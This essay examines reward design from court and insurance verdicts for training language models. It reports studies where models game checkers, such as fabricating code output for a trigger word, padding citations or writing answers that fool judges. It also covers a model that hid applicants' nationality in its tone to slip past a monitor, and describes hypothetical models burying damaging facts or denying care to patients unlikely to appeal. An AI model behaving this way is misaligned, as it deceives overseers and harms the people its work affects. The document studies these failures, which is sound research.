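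Removing one bias from a reward model can introduce the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues compared short and long correct answers to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 477 words. The oldest reward model scored the long answers higher. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove that bias, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hedging biases by deleting a direction from the reward models' internal calculations, but this did little to reduce the biases towards flattery and particular models' writing styles.

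The conditions judges work in could also bias all of them at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to reward different answers, such as ones that immediately offer strong emotional validation. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on people's preferences between answers.) Since colleagues share these conditions, checking whether they agree wouldn't expose the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test this hypothesis but haven't yet measured an effect.

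A judge can also share the model's misconceptions. Some developers reward a model's answer when it matches the majority of the model's answers to the same question. If five of eight answers give the same wrong result and two are right, the five are rewarded and the two are not. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that such errors build up during training, because the model becomes more confident in the mistakes it is rewarded for.

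### Errors that a model can trigger

An error is random if it depends on nothing about the answer except whether it is right, and systematic if it depends on another property of the answer, such as a word or format. The rate of random errors stays the same during training, but the rate of systematic errors can change as the model learns to cause or avoid them.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They built a correct checker, added one kind of error at a time, and trained two small models against it. These are the shares of new problems that the models solved on one try:

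| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of an otherwise normal solution. Once every answer in a group contained it, every answer earned the same reward, and the models stopped improving. When the word was "python", they wrote imitation code and made up its output. For the sum above, one model gave −33.05 instead of 79.637. Doing this earned more reward than working out the sum, so the models lost the ability they had started with.

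The error rate at the start of training couldn't have predicted this, because a checker with a rarely used trigger word looks almost perfect until the model starts using that word. In another experiment, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted but made the results worse, apparently because it pushed the models towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

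A model can exploit a false positive only if it produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the faulty checker did it no harm. Egashira and colleagues also tried 51 three-word phrases as triggers. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of OLMo's original answers and "let me verify" in 5.9%, and answers with either phrase were somewhat worse than average. Rewarding "reason step by" left the model right about 2% of the time. With "let me verify", it learned to do the sums without the phrase and reached 89%. Phrases that tended to accompany good answers usually spread even if they were rare, but they limited performance without destroying it.

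The trigger also has to earn rewards reliably. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and learned almost normally. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to the word's low "conditional advantage", which is how much better or worse than average the answers containing it really are. But that measure uses the true rewards, so it doesn't depend on how often the checker makes a mistake. A simpler explanation is that correct sums earned rewards more reliably than "python" did. If so, a model might still learn good work from an institution it can fool only occasionally, provided it can already do some good work.

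Egashira and colleagues planted these errors deliberately, but the effects of naturally occurring errors vary. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that incomplete tests for Python problems accepted wrong programs. They found that this raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems barely changed and the model didn't learn to exploit the gaps. They also describe a language-model judge that approved answers opening with stock phrases, and a model that learned to write "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs.

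Whether a model can exploit an error in institutional verdicts depends largely on whether the error follows from the case or from the model's work on it. If a court favours large companies, a model that writes briefs for assigned clients can't exploit that bias, because it can't change who its client is. When GRPO compares 16 briefs for the same client, an equal bonus for all of them cancels out. But a model can easily change a brief's tone, length and number of citations, so errors that depend on these are exploitable from the start. If an AI system can choose its own clients, it can also exploit a bias towards large companies.

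### Learning to persuade the judge

A reward model can also go wrong without any single trigger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) described the usual pattern, called over-optimisation. Training against a learned reward at first improves a model's performance by a more trusted standard, but performance then peaks and declines while the learned reward keeps rising (as recounted in Heath, 2026, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*). The reward model learned from ordinary answers, so a high score is more likely to be a mistake as training moves towards unusual answers.

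Later work has found the same problem with rubrics. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. During training, the judge's error rate on criteria it newly marked as met rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, the rate did not rise. Even so, when judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so the criteria themselves were partly at fault.

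People are open to influence too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models trained on human feedback learn to mislead people (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). If people can't check everything in an answer, a correct answer and a convincing wrong one earn the same reward, and the wrong one may be easier to learn. Better judges don't necessarily solve this. Gupta and Joshi report that models trained against judges that reasoned before scoring learned to write answers that fooled both those judges and the stronger judge meant to check the results.

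Persuasion is part of a lawyer's job, which makes it harder to tell good legal work from manipulation. An opposing lawyer normally exposes a misleading argument, and the court rules after hearing both sides. But if a reward model scores a new brief without the other side's reply, training lacks one of the court's main protections against being misled.

### Rewards for distant outcomes

A model gains less from persuading its evaluators if they judge its advice after the consequences are known. Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar method, in which evaluators see a simulation of what would follow from a model's answer before they score it. Court rulings and patient outcomes are attractive as rewards for the same reason. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that rewarding outcomes creates a different danger, because a model can learn a series of steps that together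 produce a high reward in a way nobody would have approved.

Suppose an AI system handles a lawsuit for two years and earns a reward if the client wins. It might learn to word the questions it emails to employees early in the case so that damaging facts never reach the written record. Each email would look harmless, and the court would rule on a misleading record. If the client won, ordinary reinforcement learning would still reinforce this way of writing emails.

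Farquhar and colleagues' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), changes what each step can earn:

- ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + an overseer's approval of the step

The overseer judges whether each step seems likely to help, without seeing what it leads to. The model can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer. For example, a senior lawyer would approve or reject each email without waiting for the ruling.

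The researchers tested this with simulated loan applications. A model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend using only the rewritten text. In the simulation, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, yet almost never set off the monitor. It had learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English teacher than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality did not change the decisions.

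The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In a further test, the researchers rewarded the rewriting step according to what a fixed copy of the decision-maker did next, and the model again learned to signal nationality through tone. A court ruling on a two-year lawsuit is such a result, so using it to reward the early steps would remove the protection. Asking experts to predict the ruling isn't entirely safe either, because they might foresee that a hidden trick will work and approve it without realising why it works. The danger is smaller when a model writes a single document from an archived file, because it has no earlier step in which to prepare a trick.

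MONA doesn't stop a model from deceiving the overseer in a single step. It also keeps the model from learning good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate, which are the ones Silver and Sutton hope to find by using real outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. In early 2025, they thought that current systems probably didn't need MONA.

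Building a good overseer is also difficult. Heath used another of the MONA tests, a simple game in which a model can cheat by blocking a camera. In the original results, the model cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never with a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, the model still didn't cheat, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, down from 99.9%. Heath's training runs were very short, which probably explains much of the gap.

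### What each fault would teach

| Fault in the verdicts | Behaviour it would teach |
|---|---|
| Silence counts as success | Making mistakes that nobody notices or can contest |
| The training data include only contested cases | Following patterns that may be reversed in ordinary cases |
| Judges share a preference for an irrelevant feature | Adding that feature to almost every answer |
| Judges mark down honest doubt | Sounding certain when the evidence is weak |
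| Certain words or formats earn undeserved approval | Producing them instead of doing the work |
| Verdicts favour certain clients or patients | Choosing those clients or patients, if the model has a choice |
| Judges can't check everything they read | Persuading them |
| A late result rewards every earlier step | Long strategies that nobody approved |

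## Does a reversal on appeal show that the first decision was wrong?

Of the five systems, the courts come closest to having an answer key, because senior judges rule on appeal whether a decision stands. A developer could train a model to draft trial judgments and reward it when they are not overturned. But whether a judgment is overturned also depends on whether anyone appeals, which judges hear the appeal and how closely they review the decision.

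### What an appeals court checks

Suppose the client in the earlier example cancels its contract over the three-week delay, and the supplier sues in a US federal court. After hearing witnesses, the trial judge finds that the client's emails told the supplier not to hurry. She rules that the client therefore waived its right to cancel, and she refuses to admit an expert report that the client submitted late. The client has 30 days to file a notice of appeal. Both sides then submit written arguments, and a panel of three judges reads them alongside the trial record. The panel hears no witnesses and normally accepts no new evidence. In the year to September 2025, panels decided 76.2% of appeals without hearing the lawyers speak, according to statistics from U.S. Courts.

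How closely the panel reviews the judge's decision depends on the client's complaint. If the client argues that the judge misunderstood the law of waiver, the panel decides that question for itself. If the client argues that she misread the emails, the panel looks only for "clear error". Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), it must accept her reading of the evidence if that reading is plausible, even if the panel's members would have decided the other way. If the complaint is about the expert report, the panel asks whether she abused her discretion, which leaves her free to choose among reasonable options. Lawyers call these rules standards of review and describe the last two as deferential. One reason for deference is that only the trial judge saw the witnesses.

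A panel can also find a mistake and still affirm. If the judge should have admitted the report but admitting it wouldn't have changed the result, the error is "harmless" and the judgment stands. Panels also usually ignore arguments that the lawyers failed to raise at trial, so an affirmed judgment may still be wrong.

A model rewarded for surviving appeals could learn to write decisions that are hard to reverse. It could base a judgment on which witness was more believable rather than on a reading of the law, since appeal panels rarely overturn such findings. It could also add a second, independent reason for the result, so that an error in the first would not change the outcome. Careful judges sometimes do both for good reasons, but the model would earn its reward even if it had believed a witness who was lying.

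### How often appeals courts reverse

Federal appeals courts reversed 7.9% of the cases they decided on the merits in the year to September 2025. These figures come from U.S. Courts, with the two groups of prisoners' petitions combined:

| Type of appeal | Decided on the merits | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Civil, between private parties | 5,602 | 11.5% |
| Civil, with the US government as a party | 1,363 | 11.4% |
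| Criminal | 6,962 | 7.5% |
| Decisions of federal agencies | 2,454 | 6.2% |
| Prisoners' petitions | 4,681 | 4.4% |
| Bankruptcy | 648 | 4.3% |

Prisoners do badly partly because nearly half of their cases in this count were only requests for permission to appeal. They also often face difficult standards of review, as the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog points out.

The median appeal took 10.2 months from the notice of appeal to the decision, and 33.6 months had passed since someone first filed the case in the lower court, according to U.S. Courts. The wait varies by region. In the year to June 2026, the median ranged from 5.8 months in the Eighth Circuit to 15.9 in the Second, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary*. (A circuit is one of the regions into which the federal appeals courts are divided.)

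Most cases are never appealed. In fiscal year 2025, U.S. Courts counted 22,812 new civil appeals and 303,563 new civil cases, or about 7.5 appeals per 100 cases. Criminal cases had about 12 appeals per 100 defendants. These ratios only roughly show how often people appeal, because the appeals come mostly from cases filed earlier, and many cases end in a settlement or guilty plea that leaves little to appeal.

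A developer would also have to decide what counts as a reversal. If a panel affirms one part of a judgment and reverses another, the official statistics count the judgment as affirmed. The legal news site Above the Law (2021) counted such cases as reversed in its analysis of trial judges' records. The same judgment could therefore earn a reward of 1 or 0, depending on the definition used.

Some reversals have nothing to do with a mistake by the trial judge. In Washington, D.C., panels reversed 153 of the 176 criminal cases they decided on the merits (86.9%), compared with 5.4% in the rest of the country. This is probably because President Trump pardoned the January 6 rioters in January 2025, while many of their appeals were pending. Courts usually cancel a conviction if a pardon arrives before the appeal is over. These reversals made up 29% of all federal criminal reversals that year, so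 a model trained on the year's results could wrongly learn to avoid whatever those judgments had in common. Above the Law gives a more ordinary example, in which a trial judge correctly applies a precedent that a higher court then overturns.

In China, an appeals court can also reverse because it has seen evidence that the first judge never saw. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese appeals courts reversed about 10% to 11% of cases from 2021 to 2023. If a tenant finds a missing rent receipt after losing at trial, the appeals court may be right to reverse even though the first judge was right on the evidence he had. Training on that reversal would penalise the model for not knowing about the receipt.

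### Which decisions people appeal

George Priest and Benjamin Klein developed the best-known model of which disputes reach a judge in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). They were writing about trials, but the same reasoning applies to appeals. Suppose that a reversal would transfer an amount V from the side that won at trial to the side that lost. The loser believes the chance of reversal is a, and the winner believes it is w. An appeal would cost them C in total. The loser will accept any settlement worth more than its expected gain from appealing, and the winner will pay anything up to its expected loss. They can therefore agree on a settlement unless

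(a − w) × V > C

If V is $1 million and the costs are $200,000, the two sides will go ahead only if the loser's estimate is more than 20 percentage points above the winner's. When a judgment is clearly right or clearly wrong, both sides' lawyers can predict the outcome, so their estimates are close and they settle. Large disagreements arise mainly in borderline cases, where small differences in how the lawyers read the record can greatly change their estimates. If both sides have the same amount at stake and estimate the odds equally well, the share of appeals that succeed approaches half as their estimates become more accurate.

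This would happen whether trial judges got 5% or 40% of their decisions wrong. It would also happen if appeals courts became more deferential, because parties would stop appealing decisions that the courts no longer reversed, and the remaining appeals would again be borderline. More wrong decisions would stand, but the reversal rate might not change.

Real reversal rates are mostly far below half, because many appeals don't fit the model's assumptions. A convicted defendant with a free lawyer has little to lose by appealing, and the prosecution has little reason to offer a settlement. People without lawyers filed half of all new federal appeals in fiscal year 2025. A study of 8,038 civil trials in state courts, quoted by the blog Wash Park Prophet (2007), found rates closer to the prediction. Parties appealed about 12% of the verdicts. Appeals courts reversed 41.5% of the outcomes that defendants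 appealed, but only 21.5% of those that plaintiffs appealed. Trial courts may make more mistakes in plaintiffs' favour, appeals judges may prefer defendants, or defendants may choose their appeals more carefully. The reversal rates can't separate these explanations, and a reward model trained on the reversals couldn't either.

Suppose a court makes 1,000 decisions, people appeal 10, and the appeals court reverses 8. The reversal rate is 80%. If the appeals court is always right, 8 of the appealed decisions were wrong and 2 were right, but nobody has checked the other 990, so the total number of wrong decisions could be anywhere from 8 to 998. If the appeals court sometimes makes mistakes or affirms wrong decisions out of deference, the range is wider.

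### Insurance denials and a "90% error rate"

This problem is central to a lawsuit about an AI tool. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older people, and their insurers often require patients to get approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that these insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

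People may be more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be lower than four in five. KFF also notes that some of the original requests may have lacked the necessary paperwork, in which case the insurer could have been right both to deny the request and to approve it later. Appeal rates vary a lot between insurers, and so do success rates. Patients at Kaiser appealed only 1.6% of denials and won 51.0% of those appeals, while patients at Centene won 95.5% of theirs. Those success rates don't show that Centene wrongly denies a larger share of requests, because different kinds of patients may be appealing at each insurer.

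The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares the patient with a database of six million others, and UnitedHealth used its predictions to cut off care that doctors had recommended. The patients and families who sued allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, on the grounds that over 90% of denials "are reversed" on appeal. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but this figure comes from a KFF study of a different kind of insurance, Affordable Care Act marketplace plans.

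If both figures did apply to nH Predict, they would reveal almost nothing about its error rate. Out of 100,000 denials, people would appeal 200 and win 180, so the number of wrong denials could be anything from 180 to 99,980. The table makes the same calculation for the other examples, again assuming that every appeal reaches the right result:

| Decisions | Appealed | Overturned, of those appealed | Wrong, at least | Wrong, at most |
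|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented court | 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| Medicare Advantage denials, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Kaiser's denials, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| nH Predict, using the complaint's figures | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |

UnitedHealth denies that the tool has a 90% error rate and that it replaced doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) adds that the claim about reversals appears to rest on data for the whole Medicare Advantage market, including other insurers' plans. The company has also described the tool as merely "a guide", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The court has dismissed most of the original claims, but the case was still going in September 2026. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth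 AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the lawsuit has forced the company to turn over internal information. A review of a random sample of denials, including ones that nobody appealed, would be much better evidence of the tool's accuracy than the reversal rate.

The complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth counted on patients being too ill, too poorly informed or too short of money to appeal, which the company denies. A model could learn the same strategy without anyone intending it if it drafted denials and lost reward for each one overturned. It could improve its score by denying care to people who seemed unlikely to appeal, such as patients with dementia who live alone.

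### How much depends on the judge

When a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, each judge should get a similar mix of strong and weak cases, so large differences in their decisions must come mainly from the judges. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag used this reasoning in *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another.

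These figures set a minimum for the two judges' mistakes. If 40% of each judge's applicants deserved asylum, the first judge must have wrongly refused at least 35% of all her applicants, and the second must have wrongly accepted at least 48% of his. Whatever the true share, the two error rates must add up to at least 83%, provided both judges had the same mix of cases and every case had a right answer. At least one judge was therefore wrong in more than 40% of cases, but we can't tell which one from the grant rates.

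Appeals panels also differ from one another. Alma Cohen's *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions* examines about 670,000 federal appeals from 1985 to 2020. Panels with more Democratic judges more often sided with the seemingly weaker party, such as an individual facing the government. This held across most kinds of case, including ones with no obvious political content. The pattern can be especially clear in politically charged cases. Schwartz and Schartz's *Trump’s ‘Superstar’ Appellate Judges Have Voted 133 to 12 in His Favor* counts the votes of President Trump's first-term appeals court appointees in 2025 cases about his administration's actions. That tally alone doesn't measure bias, since the administration could choose which defeats to appeal.

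The input to a model drafting a trial judgment wouldn't show which panel would hear an appeal. The choice of panel would therefore mostly add random noise, which would lower J and slow training. But the input would identify the circuit, and the model could learn how circuits differ. Outside Washington, D.C., reversal rates in the year to September 2025 ranged from 5.6% in the Eighth and Tenth Circuits to 14.4% in the First.

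Some differences between circuits are legitimate. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* lists 97 legal questions on which disagreements between circuits arose or deepened in 2025. A trial judge has to follow her own circuit's answer, and a drafting model should learn to do the same. But the reward would also train the model to favour whichever side the circuit's judges tend to prefer. What it learns may also become outdated. Stanzione's *Federal Appeals Court Reversal Rates Show Disparities* (2016) reports that the Seventh Circuit reversed 18.3% of decisions in 2015. Ten years later, it reversed only 8.2%.

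### Real reversals and planted errors

If reversals followed obvious mistakes, a capable model should be able to predict them from the case papers. Yang and colleagues tested this with Chinese cases. They started with 4.7 million court documents but could match only 7,351 first judgments with their appeals. Many cases had ended without an appeal or with a settlement, and the researchers discarded unreliable matches. Only 10.7% of the matched judgments, fewer than 800, were reversed.

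The test used 500 reversed judgments and 500 affirmed ones, so guessing would be right half the time. The best system was right 67.2% of the time. It split the work into identifying the disputed issues, finding the relevant laws, predicting the result and writing the judgment. Two models built for legal work scored below 38%. The test was easier than real forecasting in one respect, because the models received any new facts as the appeals court had described them in its judgment.

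In *AR-BENCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered Chinese criminal judgments by hand to add mistakes, such as a wrong charge or a prison term above the legal maximum. Qwen3-Max, one of the best of the 14 models they tested, was 92.0% accurate when asked whether a judgment contained an error and 74.1% accurate when asked to correct the errors.

The two accuracy figures aren't directly comparable because the second test had unequal numbers of sound and altered judgments. The Youden index (J) allows for this. Measured against the answers each test treated as correct, J was about 0.80 for Qwen3-Max on the planted errors and 0.34 for the best system on real reversals. The models and tasks differed, and both tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. Still, the gap makes sense, because anyone can check a prison term against the statute, while a real reversal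 may depend on new evidence or on a question that divides good judges.

Planted errors could therefore be a useful source of training rewards, because they are easy to produce, the developer knows the right answer, and nobody has to wait for an appeal. However, a model would learn to catch only the kinds of mistake that somebody had thought to plant. Li and colleagues also treated the original judgments as correct, so a model that spotted a mistake the judge had actually made would be marked wrong.

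### What happens when judges are scored

Some institutions have tried to use reviews and reversals to measure their own judges. The Board of Veterans' Appeals rules on American veterans' claims for disability and other benefits. Its quality programme checked a random sample of about 5% of decisions before the Board issued them, which avoided the problem of selective appeals. The Board reported the share without errors as its accuracy rate.

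David Ames, Cassandra Handan-Nader, Daniel Ho and David Marcus evaluated the programme in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020). The Board chose decisions for review at random, so the researchers could compare reviewed decisions with the rest. Across nearly 600,000 cases, the review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court above the Board overturned its decisions. The Board reported that more than 90% of its decisions were accurate, but the court sent back most of the decisions it considered. Some of that gap may arise because veterans have more reason to appeal decisions that look wrong. But the researchers concluded that the programme probably failed by design, because finding more errors would have lowered the accuracy rate that the Board wanted to report.

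A model rewarded by such a programme would learn to pass the Board's review, which did little to prevent reversals. The Board could also raise the model's apparent accuracy by telling its reviewers to be more lenient. Random sampling solves the selection problem only if the reviewers are free to find mistakes.

Chinese courts have gone further and penalised individual judges for reversals. Carl Minzner describes the results in *Judicial Disciplinary Systems for Incorrectly Decided Cases* (2009). Judges who feared a reversal asked the higher court how to decide a case before they ruled on it. This made a reversal less likely, but the losing party then had to appeal to a court that had already given its opinion. Judges could also press the parties to accept mediation, because neither side can appeal a mediated agreement. Chinese courts were also promoting mediation as a policy, so fear of reversal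 wasn't the only reason for this pressure.

A drafting model scored on reversals could learn similar habits, such as imitating the appeals court's past opinions, including the mistaken ones. If it also advised the parties, it could push them to settle even when one of them had a strong case and deserved a ruling.

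## What have models learned when rewarded for matching court rulings?

Parties appeal only a small share of judgments, so researchers who train models on court records mostly treat the original judgment, usually a trial court's, as the correct answer. In this task, called legal judgment prediction, the model reads the facts of a case and what the plaintiff or prosecutor asks for, reasons about the law, and predicts the court's order. A program or a second model compares the prediction with the real order and rewards a match.

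Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, trained a model in much the same way on multiple-choice legal exam questions, which examiners write to have a right answer. A judgment, however, records what one court decided, and it stays in the answer key even if an appeals court later reverses it, unless the developer removes it.

### Facts that give away the answer

The facts in these datasets commonly come from the judgment, which the judge wrote after deciding the case. Suppose a tenant says she reported a leak in March, and her landlord says he first heard of it in June. Before the ruling, their lawyers have these two accounts and an ambiguous text message. If the judge believes the tenant, the judgment may simply state that she reported the leak in March, and it may leave out a dozen other complaints that turned out not to matter. A model given this version doesn't have to work out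 whom to believe or which facts are important, which may be the hardest parts of the case.

A case summary can contain much of the legal analysis that the model is supposed to do. In an example from *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the model must say what judgment a Chinese court should give a man who "illegally sold gasoline" without the required licences and later "voluntarily surrendered". The answer key includes the charge of illegal business operations and the article of the criminal law on voluntary surrender.

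A developer could measure this leak by giving the same model only the papers the parties filed before the ruling. The training studies described here didn't do this, so their scores probably overstate how well the models would do on a live case.

### From a court order to a tree of issues

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a court's reasoning makes a better reward than its final order. The paper's dataset, LEGIT, contains 24,406 civil and administrative judgments by Korean district courts. A language model turned each judgment into a tree of issues. The plaintiff's demand and the court's order are at the top of the tree, and the issues the order depended on are below them, each with a party's argument and the court's conclusion.

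In one case, the beneficiary of an insurance policy demanded payment after a death. The insurer had to pay if the death resulted from a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. Whether the cause was external depended on whether the person had choked or had died of an existing illness. The court dismissed the claim. A model could predict the dismissal without analyzing the cause of death, and it would still be rewarded if the reward depended only on the court's order.

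The LEGIT score gives up to 10 points: 5 for matching the final order, up to 2 for mentioning the court's issues, and up to 3 for reaching the court's conclusions on those issues. Two groups of Korean lawyers separately checked model answers to 44 cases against the trees, and their scores agreed closely, at 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. So lawyers can reliably tell whether an answer follows the court's reasoning, though they weren't asked whether the court was right. The better language-model graders agreed less closely with the lawyers, at 0.62 to 0.74. The grader that Lee and colleagues examined in most detail was too lenient, often accepting a similar but different legal concept.

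Lee and colleagues extracted the facts from the whole judgment because its "Facts" section often leaves out details needed to settle an issue. This makes the cases solvable but gives the model more material that the judge had already sorted.

They then used GRPO to train Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, once with a reward for the final order alone and once with the full LEGIT score. These are the results on 300 test cases:

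| Reward used in training | LEGIT score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.02 |
| Final order only | 4.31 |
| Issue tree | 4.77 |

As expected, the model trained on the LEGIT score did better on that score, but it also got more final orders right than the model rewarded only for the order. This is probably because, when all eight sampled answers get the order wrong, the issue tree can still separate an answer that went wrong at the last step from one that misunderstood the whole case.

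Lee and colleagues ran each kind of training only once, so some of the difference could be chance. To remove cases that depend on a judge's discretion, they also excluded all criminal cases and any civil judgment containing terms such as "compensation for damages" or "negligence rate", a rule that would exclude most ordinary accident and malpractice suits. In the remaining cases, the law largely determines the order once the facts are settled, so they are the part of a court's work most like mathematics.

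### Why the trained model raised fewer issues

After training on the issue trees, the model reached more correct conclusions but mentioned fewer of the court's issues. The drop seems odd at first, because the score never directly penalises raising an issue. The model earns the points for mentioning an issue even if it gets that issue wrong.

The penalty comes through the rest of the answer. Lee and colleagues found that getting a sub-issue wrong did more harm to the conclusion above it than leaving the sub-issue out. Suppose a case has seven issues, which is typical of LEGIT, and the model would decide one of them correctly half the time. Raising that issue earns an average of

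2/7 + 0.5 × 3/7 = 0.5 points

The final order is worth 5 points. If discussing the issue makes the model more than 10 percentage points less likely to get the order right, it will score higher on average by leaving the issue out. Training then favours answers that stick to straightforward issues. Lee and colleagues inferred this explanation from the pattern of errors and didn't test it by changing the point values.

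Giving more points for mentioning issues might help, but a model could then list every issue it could think of, because the score doesn't penalize irrelevant ones. Lee and colleagues had more success with coverage when they gave the original model possibly relevant statutes and precedents to read. This raised its score by about 0.4 without any training and also improved its conclusions.

### Genuine statutes, cited again and again

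Language models sometimes invent laws, so a reward for citing genuine ones seems sensible. Hu and colleagues tested such a reward on Qwen3-8B. They had already trained the model to imitate worked answers to questions drawn from Chinese court documents. They then used reinforcement learning with rewards for matching the court's decisions, plus a reward equal to

genuine citations ÷ all citations

A citation counted as genuine if its name, number and wording matched a real law. The accuracy column below measures how well the statutes the model applied matched those in the answer key:

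| Training | Reward for genuine citations | Statute accuracy | Citations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.542 | 0.667 | 3.18 |
| Citation reward always on | 0.934 | 0.669 | 12.46 |
| Citation reward switched off when progress stalled | 0.761 | 0.681 | 4.27 |

With the reward always on, the model learned to repeat itself. An answer that cites two genuine statutes and one invented one scores 0.67, the share of its citations that are genuine. Citing one of the genuine statutes nine more times raises the score to 0.92 (11 of 12) without removing the invented one. Counting each statute once would prevent this, but a model could then pad its answers with genuine but irrelevant laws.

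Hu and colleagues' solution, reward scheduling, uses one extra reward at a time and regularly tests the model on separate cases. When the model's score on those cases stops improving, they switch off the extra reward and restore the best earlier version. This reduced the repetition because the tests measured something other than the citation reward. But the answers to those cases also came from court documents, so the method can't detect a mistake that courts keep making.

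Their results also suggest that most of the improvement came from imitation. On a set of 3,462 Chinese cases, imitation raised the model's average score from 0.641 to 0.767. Further training that rewarded the model only for matching decisions brought it to 0.768, and reward scheduling brought it to 0.779.

### Rewarding each step of a criminal judgment

Reinforcement learning helped more in *JPO* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Juris Policy Optimization has a model set out the facts of a Chinese criminal case, find the statute, name the charge and predict the sentence. Three quarters of the reward depends mainly on whether the model's statutes, charge and sentence match the court's, with partial credit for a close sentence. The rest depends on whether the answer contains all four steps and whether each step fits the next.

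A small Qwen model scored 0.391 on predicting court sentences after imitation training, 0.454 with a reward for outcomes alone, and 0.536 with the full method. Part of the last gain came from weighting parts of the answer differently during training. As with LEGIT, rewarding the reasoning also improved the final answer.

One of the rewards for consistency is generally highest when the predicted sentence equals the average for that charge. This helps in ordinary cases but discourages unusual sentences for unusual offenders. If courts have sentenced some crime too harshly in the past, the model would learn that harshness from both the individual judgments and the average.

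Another consistency reward estimates how probable each statute is given the facts, then averages this over the statutes the model cites. The probabilities of all statutes add up to 1, so an answer that correctly cites two can't average more than 0.5. This favors citing fewer statutes, although the reward for matching the court's list encourages the model to include all the statutes the court cited. Leaving out a secondary statute was still the most common remaining error, at 27.5%.

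Kang and colleagues' best evidence that a model learned some law comes from 500 cases in which legal collaborators changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs. After the full training, a larger Qwen model changed its statute, charge or sentence in the right direction 83% of the time, compared with 61% after imitation alone and 43% before any training. A model that had only learned to produce typical judgments would have done worse.

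The result depended on how the researchers prepared the imitation examples, in which a teacher model wrote the reasoning after seeing the verdict. When the teacher could argue backwards from the verdict, the model trained on its examples passed the changed-fact test only 60% of the time. The pass rate was 83% when the researchers told the teacher to reason forwards from the facts. The trained model also did worse on cases unlike its training data. Its sentencing score fell from 0.551 in cases with one defendant to 0.351 in cases with several.

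### Checking legal reasoning without a court

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose rewarding a language model for translating legal rules into programs, without relying on court rulings. The model would write in an extended version of Catala, a programming language designed for statutes and their exceptions. A separate checker would give full reward to a well-formed program that passes a set of tests, partial reward to a well-formed one that fails, and nothing to the rest. The tests would come from legal commentaries and worked examples.

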